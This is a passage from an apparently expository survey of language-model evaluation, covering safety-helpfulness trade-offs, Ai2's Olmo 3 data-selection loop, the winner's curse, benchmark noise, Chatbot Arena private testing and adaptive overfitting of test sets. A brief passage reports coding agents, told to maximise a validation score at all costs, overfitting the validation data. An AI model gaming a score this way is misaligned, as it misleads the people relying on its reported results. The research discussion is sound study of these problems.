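$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}$$

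When safety training came first, an average of 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training. In the opposite order, safety training left only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains.

The models that gained most in safety lost most in helpfulness. The relationship was close to linear, with differences in one accounting for 77% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once produced a result on the same line. Yet the training data included attempts by GPT-5.1, which averaged above 2 out of 3 on both measures, so doing well on both was possible.

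The line supports only cautious conclusions. Training on both aims used about 2,100 to 3,600 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for either aim alone. Plaut tested one benchmark and one training method on small models, and acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been weak, which would also explain why safety persisted after it.

### Trade-offs that come from the measure

Some of the conflict in these experiments comes from how the researchers defined helpfulness. Under ToolEmu's original instructions, the grader rewarded agents for completing the task safely. Plaut removed every mention of safety to keep the two measures separate. An agent that guesses the patient's new dose can then score 3 for helpfulness, while one that asks the user scores about 2, although a doctor would probably reverse those scores. Asking also ends the run, so the agent never finishes the task with the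 right dose.

The definition doesn't explain everything, though. An agent could score 3 on both measures by using its tools to find the right dose before acting. Across the attempts in the training data, the two scores were almost unrelated. Even so, the training didn't produce agents that were both safe and helpful.

The conflict is more direct in *Safe RLHF*, where an example prompt asks how to become a serial killer. Raters are supposed to rank a full answer above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. Under these labels, any model that learns to refuse such requests scores lower on helpfulness by definition. This isn't a problem as long as the safety limit overrides the helpfulness score, but it makes a chart of helpfulness against safety look worse than most users' experience would be.

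Redefining a measure can also shrink a trade-off. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training on two models otherwise built the same way. Human raters judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. So at least part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety came from teaching models to choose between full compliance and refusal. But an automated grader recorded the largest gain in helpfulness on clearly malicious prompts, where a flat refusal scored 1 out of 4 and a refusal with safety information scored 2. Some of that gain reflects politer and more informative refusals, which are worth having but aren't what the user asked for.

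Poor measures can also hide a loss of capability. A model that can no longer write coherent sentences can't write usable instructions for a weapon, so it may look safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) therefore marks checkpoints whose answers to safety questions have become unusually garbled. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, the untuned model was technically safe, but graders rated most of its answers to harmless prompts as poor. None of the tuned versions was safe, helpful and fluent at once.

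When two scores move in opposite directions, a team can start by reading the answers that caused the change and trying to write better ones. If someone can write an answer that should do well on both measures, the prompt doesn't force a trade-off. If graders mark that answer down, the fault is in the measure. Otherwise, the team should look for a fault in the training data or the reward. For some dual-use prompts, such as the one about setting off a firework, nobody will be able to write such an answer, and the developer has to decide how much detail the model should give.

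## Turning scores into changes to the model

Developers rarely publish how they act on their scores, but Ai2 did so for its open Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes which tests Ai2 ran while building the models and what it changed as a result.

The loop is easiest to see in midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the models read 100 billion tokens of carefully chosen text. It went roughly like this:

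1. Someone on the team finds or creates a data set that might improve a skill such as mathematics.
2. The team trains a copy of the model on 10 billion tokens, half from the new data and half from web pages. It usually trains another copy on web pages alone, since extra training of any kind can raise scores.
3. The team runs the same tests on both copies.
4. If the new data helps, the team adds it to a full 100-billion-token mixture and checks whether the data sets still help in combination.
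5. The team briefly fine-tunes the resulting model and tests it again, because a gain could disappear in later training.
6. The results guide the search for more data.

The team tested five major versions of the full mixture. For mathematics alone, it tried 25 data sources in 80 short runs and kept five.

### How directly a score acts on the model

In the loosest arrangement, people read the failed answers and decide what to change. A reader can notice that the grader was wrong, or that failures in history, law and cookery all come from overlooking the word "not". The team can then write training examples that address the cause, including in subjects the test doesn't cover. A reader can also ignore a failure that matters only for the test. But reading is slow, and two readers may suggest different fixes.

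Teams can also use scores to choose among versions they have already trained. At the supervised fine-tuning stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model with four different learning rates (how far each training step moves the model). They then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging checkpoints before choosing one. Selection puts no test material into the training data, and one choice among four versions carries at most two bits of information about the test, so it is hard to fit a test closely this way, at least until the team has repeated the choice many times.

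Ai2 used the same principle to choose its pre-training data. It trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different proportions of web topics and other sources. Models this small get almost every maths problem wrong, so their accuracy says little about which data is better. The team instead measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{correct answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

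Lower scores are better. If the answer is four characters long, a model that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores about 2.5, and one that gives it 1 in a million scores about 5. Both would probably fail the problem, but the first is closer to solving it.

For each task, the team fitted a formula that predicted the score from the proportions of data, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The resulting mixture contained far more science and software pages than the web does. In larger trial models with a billion parameters, it improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte and worsened the scores on 13 of 54 tasks, none by much. The choice of tests strongly affected the mixture. When the team optimised for tests that emphasised question answering, maths or coding, the resulting mixture favoured that skill.

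The link is tighter when developers build training data to resemble a benchmark. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, comes with 7,500 training examples. For each one, Ai2 generated 100 similar problems, with solutions in Python and discussions of those solutions in English. A short run on equal parts of this material and web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, by 13.9. (Both gains are relative to the model before the short run, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself.)

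This is a quick way to teach a skill, and it's reasonable if the benchmark represents the skill well. The similar gain on GSM8K suggests that the model learned more than the format of MATH problems. Ai2 also developed a way to remove test material from the training mixture. But even with copies of the test questions removed, the generated data still resembles those questions, as intended.

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* that this has become the normal way to build language models. Researchers used to split a data set at random into training and test examples, so the two resembled each other. Now someone publishes a hard benchmark first, and developers respond by creating similar fine-tuning examples and practice environments for reinforcement learning. In effect, they turn the evaluation distribution (the kinds of problem in the test)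 into a training distribution.

To see how much fine-tuning could do alone, Hassid and colleagues skipped pre-training and trained models with random parameters directly on large public collections of worked maths or coding problems. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, and a 14-billion-parameter one scored 51% on a set of competitive programming problems. These scores are high for models never trained on ordinary web pages, though pre-trained models scored 8 to 20 points higher.

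Both collections were filtered to remove problems that closely matched the benchmarks, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that a model can do well on these benchmarks with little general knowledge, but not that it learned only the benchmarks. Training on three million maths problems also teaches a model some maths, and measuring how much would require a different kind of test.

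The most direct way to train on an evaluation is to use the benchmark's grader or rubric to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The last training stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model used general chat and problems whose answers a program can check, as on a maths benchmark. After the first release, Ai2 continued its best run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. With a rubric, the points for each criterion can become the reward.

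Reinforcement learning is attractive because it provides more feedback than comparing checkpoints. A team that compares two checkpoints on 500 questions can make one decision from the results, whereas reinforcement learning can adjust the model after every batch of answers. But nobody reads most of those answers, so the model can learn to produce ones that score well without satisfying the user.

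### The Olmo 3 test suites

To evaluate the base model before fine-tuning, Ai2 assembled OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tasks, more than four times as many as it had used for Olmo 2. Ai2 used the Easy suite, which is scored in bits per byte, to make decisions with small models using little compute. It used the Main suite, which mostly scores the model's actual answers, to make decisions about midtraining and the final pre-training run. It averaged the results over groups of similar tasks because it wanted data that improved coding in general, not just the score on one coding test.

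The team held out four more benchmarks (MMLU Pro, DeepMind Math, LBPP and BBH) to guard against overfitting. It did not run them on the base model until its release, though BBH also appears among the tests for the fine-tuned models. Ai2 had similarly divided the tests for Tülu 3, its 2024 post-training recipe, into one group for development and another that stayed unseen until the end.

The held-out results make an interesting comparison with Marin 32B, another fully open model, from Stanford:

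| Tests | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Olmo 3's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, development average | 61.9 | 49.3 | 26% |
| Maths, held out (DeepMind Math) | 29.6 | 26.7 | 11% |
| Coding, development average | 39.7 | 30.8 | 29% |
| Coding, held out (LBPP) | 21.8 | 17.3 | 26% |

The coding lead is nearly as large on the held-out test, but the maths lead is less than half as large. Some of the maths gain may therefore be specific to MATH and GSM8K, which are both in the development average. The evidence is thin, though, because each skill has only one held-out test and DeepMind Math may contain problems that neither team trained for.

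### How much of a gain is luck

Suppose a checkpoint can answer a share *p* of all possible questions of some kind. Its score on a random sample of *n* questions will differ from *p* by chance, and the typical size of that difference is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

With 500 questions and a true pass rate of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points. That sounds tolerable for one checkpoint, but luck inflates the highest of several scores, and the inflation grows with the number of checkpoints. If all the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score will on average be:

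| Checkpoints tested | Expected score of the best | Excess over the true 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 82.8% | 2.8 |
| 150 | 84.7% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 5.8 |

The best of 150 looks nearly 5 points better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize the most.

The table is too pessimistic for most teams because their checkpoints all answer the same 500 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the checkpoints look too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. Only luck that differs between checkpoints can produce a false winner. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the winner's extra advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from 4.7 points to about 2.4.

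Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on real leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from real software projects and had results for 173 systems. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the tasks, ranked the systems again, and measured how far each new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.

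That is far below the roughly 5 points that the simple calculation would give for 173 systems. Shared tasks explain part of the gap, but these systems also differ so much in ability that luck can't put a poor one first. A team's own checkpoints are often much closer in ability, so luck may add more than 0.9 points to the winner's score.

Even 0.9 points matters at the top of the table, where seven of the 13 increases in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025 were smaller than that. In the redrawn tests, each of the two tied leaders came first only about 30% of the time, and the third-placed system did so 26% of the time. The excess is larger on small tests, and was an estimated 3.9 points on a LiveBench test of instruction following with only 50 tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks, so a team can't remove it by writing a few more questions.

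### Telling a real improvement from a lucky one

A team can compare two checkpoints more precisely, without adding questions, by looking at their results question by question. Suppose checkpoint A gets 400 of 500 questions right and B gets 410. If the two had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so a 2-point lead would mean little. When they answer the same questions, the team can ignore those on which A and B had the same result. If they differed on 14 questions and B was right on 12 of them, B is very probably better. The same scores could also arise if they differed on 100 questions and B was right on 55, in which case the lead could easily be luck.

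Some of the remaining noise comes from the model, which usually generates text partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Averaging several answers to each question, generated with different random seeds, reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for an ordinary comparison to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

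Wang also applied this to two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, but couldn't distinguish them with an unpaired comparison on SWE-bench Verified. In a paired comparison, the better run was 1.7 standard errors ahead, which is suggestive. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints increased the lead to 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Prediction noise was larger than data noise in most of Wang's paired comparisons, so averaging is often worth the computing time.

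Repeated runs can also give false confidence. If a team runs the same test ten times and gets nearly the same score each time, it has learned that prediction noise is small. It still doesn't know how the model would do on another 500 questions, because every run used the same questions.

Training has random elements of its own, such as the order of the data, so a change to the recipe may score better only because that particular run went well. Averaging more answers from the same checkpoint won't reveal this. Repeating the training with several seeds checks for it directly but takes a lot of compute. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found an indicator that takes less. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting values in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs were largely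 the same ones whose scores fluctuated most between the last few checkpoints of a single run. A team can therefore get a rough idea of training noise from checkpoints it has already saved.

None of this corrects for the inflation that comes from picking the highest score. The simplest remedy is a confirmation run, in which the team fixes its choice and then tests the winner on questions it didn't use to choose. Xu and colleagues simulated this by randomly splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. On average across the benchmarks, the winner's score on the half used to choose it differed from its score on the other half by 2.4 points. Their statistical correction reduced the gap to 0.7 points, so it is a reasonable substitute when a team has no fresh questions.

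*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar procedure for automated searches for better prompts. The developer freezes a shortlist when the search ends, then evaluates it on a separate pool of questions. In the paper's experiments, reporting the winning prompt's score from the search instead could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. The same logic applies to checkpoints, although the experiments did not include any.

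The winner's curse can occasionally help. Suppose the team chose the current checkpoint partly because it got lucky on a set of questions, and now compares a new candidate with it on the same questions. The candidate has to beat an inflated score, so the comparison errs towards keeping the old model. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that this limits false upgrades, provided that the choice of candidate didn't depend on the earlier results. Hill-climbing teams usually break this condition, because they design the candidate after reading the old model's failures on those questions.

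### Which benchmarks are worth running

Some benchmarks are poor guides even when a team analyses them carefully. Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to identify them without much compute. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation in scores between the last few checkpoints of a training run, each divided by the average score.

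To test the ratio of signal to noise, they used models trained on 25 data sets. For every pair of data sets, they checked whether small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, ranked the pair in the same order as models with a billion. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted how often the rankings agreed, but their ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks (R² = 0.626). HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but the models' scores are so close together that even a little noise can change their order.

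Ai2 applied this method to Olmo 3. It replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could, and dropped some benchmarks altogether. One was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no". The team also removed CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, from the coding average. CruxEval measures a useful skill, but its noise would have obscured the results of the other tests.

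A benchmark with a high ratio separates models consistently, but it may not measure anything useful. A grader that rewarded only length would probably have a very high ratio. The evidence is also limited to knowledge, maths and coding tests on fairly small models, so teams that measure safety or helpfulness would need to check their own tests.

### The best of 27 on Chatbot Arena

Choosing the best of many versions caused a public dispute in 2025. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating on an Elo-like scale. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues showed that some companies had tested many versions privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which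 has its own models on the leaderboard.

To see what private testing could gain, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated a company with many versions of varying quality. In one passage they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

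LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes came in. That estimate is believable, because a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If the errors are independent, a simple calculation gives a gain of about 14 points for the best of 50 identical models.

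Much of the disagreement is about what to count. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, separates luck from real differences between versions, and treats finding the best version as part of a benchmark's purpose. But the best version on Chatbot Arena is the one its voters like most, and a company that tries 27 versions has 27 chances to find a style that appeals to them. Collecting new votes removes the luck but not this advantage, because the votes come from the same kind of voter.

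The operators had also said that they published only the released model's score, and that this prevented companies from reporting their highest score. Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that a company could still use the private scores to decide which model to release.

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different data mixtures, and raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the live site. The experiment still shows how much training on data that resembles a test can raise a model's score on that test.

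The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several versions privately. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. The new votes serve as a confirmation run, but visitors still can't see how many other versions the company tried.

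## What repeated use does to a test set

When a team picks the best of several checkpoints, luck inflates the winner's score even if the team made all of them before seeing any results. In hill-climbing, the team also uses each result to design the next checkpoint, which it tests on the same questions. Over many rounds the models can fit those particular questions, so scores rise faster than ability. This is called adaptive overfitting. It can happen without contamination, even if the questions never leave a locked server, because the scores alone carry information about the answers.

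### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a test has *n* questions drawn at random from all questions of some kind, and a model's true score is the share of all such questions it would get right. For one model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the measured score is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²*n*). With *k* models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

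$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* scores are within ε of the truth. For 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Models tested | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points |

The margin grows slowly because *k* is inside a logarithm. Judging by the table, a team could reuse the same 1,000 questions almost indefinitely.

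But the calculation only works if the team fixed all *k* models before it saw any scores. As Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder*, if a team designs a model in response to earlier scores, that model depends on the test questions, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

The bound holds again if *k* counts every model the team might have built after every sequence of scores it might have seen. A score on a 1,000-question test has 1,001 possible values, so ten rounds have about 10³⁰ possible histories, each of which could lead to a different eleventh model. Setting *k* to 10³⁰ widens the margin for that model to 19 points. If the team had learned only whether each checkpoint beat the previous best, there would be at most 1,024 histories, and the margin would be 7.3 points. The margin therefore depends on the amount of feedback as well as the number of models.

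A wide margin doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, since the bound covers the worst case, but the actual error can come fairly close to that bound.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt described an attack on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants submit a list of answers and see its score on a public leaderboard, but never see the correct answers. For yes-or-no questions, the attack works like this:

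1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Discard the lists that score below 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. The lists score about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The 500 or so lists in the upper half score 51.3% on average, so on a typical question about 256 of the 500 have the right answer. A majority vote among them combines these small advantages and gets about 71% of the questions right. On new questions it would get 50%, like a random guess. The test score is therefore 21 points too high, about three times the margin for 1,000 models fixed in advance, even though only the last submission used earlier scores.

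The inflation grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles it. Blum and Hardt's experiment used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The standard leaderboard greatly overstated the final submission's accuracy, which was still only about 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but rounding doesn't stop the attack unless it is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

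An analyst who seems careful can overfit a test set in much the same way as one who submits random answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no attribute could predict the label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples and 50% on fresh ones. A team runs a similar risk when it merges ten changes to its fine-tuning data that each raised the development score by half a point.

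### Releasing less information

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that compares each submission's score with the contestant's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

This defeats the majority vote because random lists rarely set records. Among 1,000 random scores, only seven or eight are expected to be records, and the margin rules out some of those. A vote among so few lists does little better than the luckiest of them. Even against a deliberate attacker, the Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of *k*/*n*.

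When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest, the one real competition on which they tried it, only a few of the top ten changed places. The Ladder assumes that each contestant has a single best score to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

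Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout gives an analyst more detail than the Ladder when something has gone wrong. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, uses an open data set, which the analyst can study freely, and a hidden one:

1. The analyst asks for the score of a model.
2. The algorithm computes the score on both sets.
3. If the two are close, it returns the open score, so the analyst learns only that the hidden score is similar.
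4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise and deducts one unit from a budget. Once the budget is spent, it stops answering.

Thresholdout adds a little noise to the threshold and to the scores it reports, which hides the influence of any single test question. The technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's records. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting, and its estimates were off by no more than about that much. The hidden set can last for a very large number of queries as long as the analyst rarely overfits to the open set.

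A development set that the team reads freely could serve as the open set, which doesn't have to be training data. But neither method protects the open set, because a team that reads the model's wrong answers can fit the model to those questions, even if the leaderboard is carefully designed.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

Reusing a test set has done surprisingly little harm in practice, given how much it can do in theory. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and reported both results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The table gives a weak and a strong model for each benchmark.

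| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their old level. If a decade of overfitting had caused the drops, the newest models should have dropped the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from, but they dropped less than older models. Each point gained on the original test went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the order of the models hardly changed.

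This argument could miss some overfitting, because better models may also cope better with harder images. Kaggle provides a cleaner test. It usually splits each competition's test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. Both parts are equally hard, so a difference between the scores suggests overfitting.

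*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most competitions with large gaps between the scores had another problem, such as a non-random split or a test set of a few hundred examples. These results correct the impression given by *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting.

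Other evidence is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed automatic searches for the best training settings and found at least some overtuning in about 40% of them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning on the test set is common, and that no earlier study had isolated its effect when researchers tune every model in a comparison that way.

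### Why the worst case is rare

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers often behave as if they were using the Ladder. If they respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, most small fluctuations in the scores don't affect what they do next. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), a test is also harder to overfit when each question has more possible answers, such as 1,000 image labels rather than yes or no.

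A third explanation is that good methods are simple to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with Claude-based agents that developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and reward modelling. One agent searched for a good recipe, and a second summarised it in 32 tokens. A fresh agent given only the summary and the training data largely matched the original performance. A summary that short can't contain much about thousands of individual test examples, so most of the gain must have been real.

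Bertran and colleagues also ran agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 test examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error was about 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. For these tasks, at least, the detailed scores that make overfitting possible did little to help agents find better models.

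However, when the agents could access the validation data and had instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The reassuring evidence may therefore depend on developers wanting a good model as well as a good score.

An automated search can also overfit without any such instruction. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could check its methods only against results from six models. Over 34 attempts, the prediction error on those six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Six models are a very small test set, and the agent saw its exact error after each attempt.

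*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard for such searches. In each of 200 rounds, a language model suggested up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest types. The system tested the changes on the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples each round and reported to the language model only which change, if any, it had accepted. It also required stronger evidence as the number of possible feedback histories grew. All the changes it accepted were real improvements, whereas up to 20.7% of those accepted by the other methods in the comparison were not. Its final program scored within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

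The drawback is that the system misses small improvements. Suppose there are 2,000 test questions, the old and new versions differ on 10% of them, and the acceptable risk of any false improvement is 5%. Sun and colleagues' formula puts the smallest gain that the system can reliably detect at about 2.7 points in the first round and about 6.5 points by round 50, after five accepted changes. A team that improves by half a point at a time would need a much larger test.

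### Many criteria, many winners

The ImageNet and Kaggle evidence comes from tests with one main score. A language model usually has many scores, and people disagree about how to weight them. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied a leaderboard with *d* criteria and a hidden set of questions. Developers submit *k* models in turn, and each model may depend on earlier feedback. After each submission, someone chooses how to weight the criteria, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score so far.

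The Ladder works because records are rare, but with several criteria many models can be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria, on which lower scores are better:

| Model | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | How it sets a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | It has no competition yet |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | With equal weights, it scores 0.4 and the first scores 0.5 |
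| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | On criterion 2 alone, it scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.4 |

When models are scored on two criteria, each new model can set a record under some weighting of the two, even if no model beats another on both. Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest series in which every new model becomes the best by a fixed margin under some weighting of the criteria. This capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, and each record can reveal something about the test set's hidden questions.

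Their main result concerns *n*\*, the smallest number of questions per criterion that keeps the reported scores accurate whatever the developers do. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed risk of failure,

$$n_\star = \begin{cases} \Theta(\log k) & \text{if } d \text{ is fixed} \\ \Theta(\sqrt{k}) & \text{if } d \ge C \log k \end{cases}$$

where Θ means "grows in proportion to" and *C* is a constant. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32. In between, the cost of reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches √*k*. The result doesn't specify the constants, so a team can't use it to work out how many questions to write.

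The √*k* requirement remains even if the leaderboard hides the scores and shows only an approximately best model. Limiting how people can weight the criteria helps more. If they can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches √*k* only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Publishing every model's score on every criterion removes this protection, because anyone can then combine the scores with any weights.

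Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. The attack is a version of the majority vote:

1. Choose two existing models with different strengths.
2. Create thousands of routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of the two models at random.
3. Submit the routers and keep those that look good in the feedback.
4. Build a final router that sends each prompt to the model that most of the kept routers chose.

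Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task if the router was on the Pareto frontier of the submissions so far. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. They repeated it 250 times with different splits between reused and held-out questions.

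| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference, in points, between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile across the 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that beat or tied with every real model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

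The effect of the feedback type is clearest on HELM Lite, which has ten tasks. Scalar feedback almost never revealed a random router's score, because random routers hardly ever beat the best real model overall. Pareto feedback revealed about 13,000 such scores per trial, because it withheld a router's score only if the router was worse on every task. Requiring a clear improvement helped only partly. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut the false-winner rate to 8.4% with scalar feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback.

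Allouah and Duchi note that the attacks reveal a vulnerability but leave open how often ordinary development runs into it. Teams don't develop models by submitting 32,768 random routers. They produce far fewer checkpoints, which often make the same mistakes, and this should limit how many separate records those checkpoints can set. But the good experience with ImageNet can't settle the question for a test with many scores.

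### Headline scores and breakdowns

If a team chooses checkpoints by only three scores, for helpfulness, safety and factuality, Allouah and Duchi's result is mildly reassuring, because the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of checkpoints.

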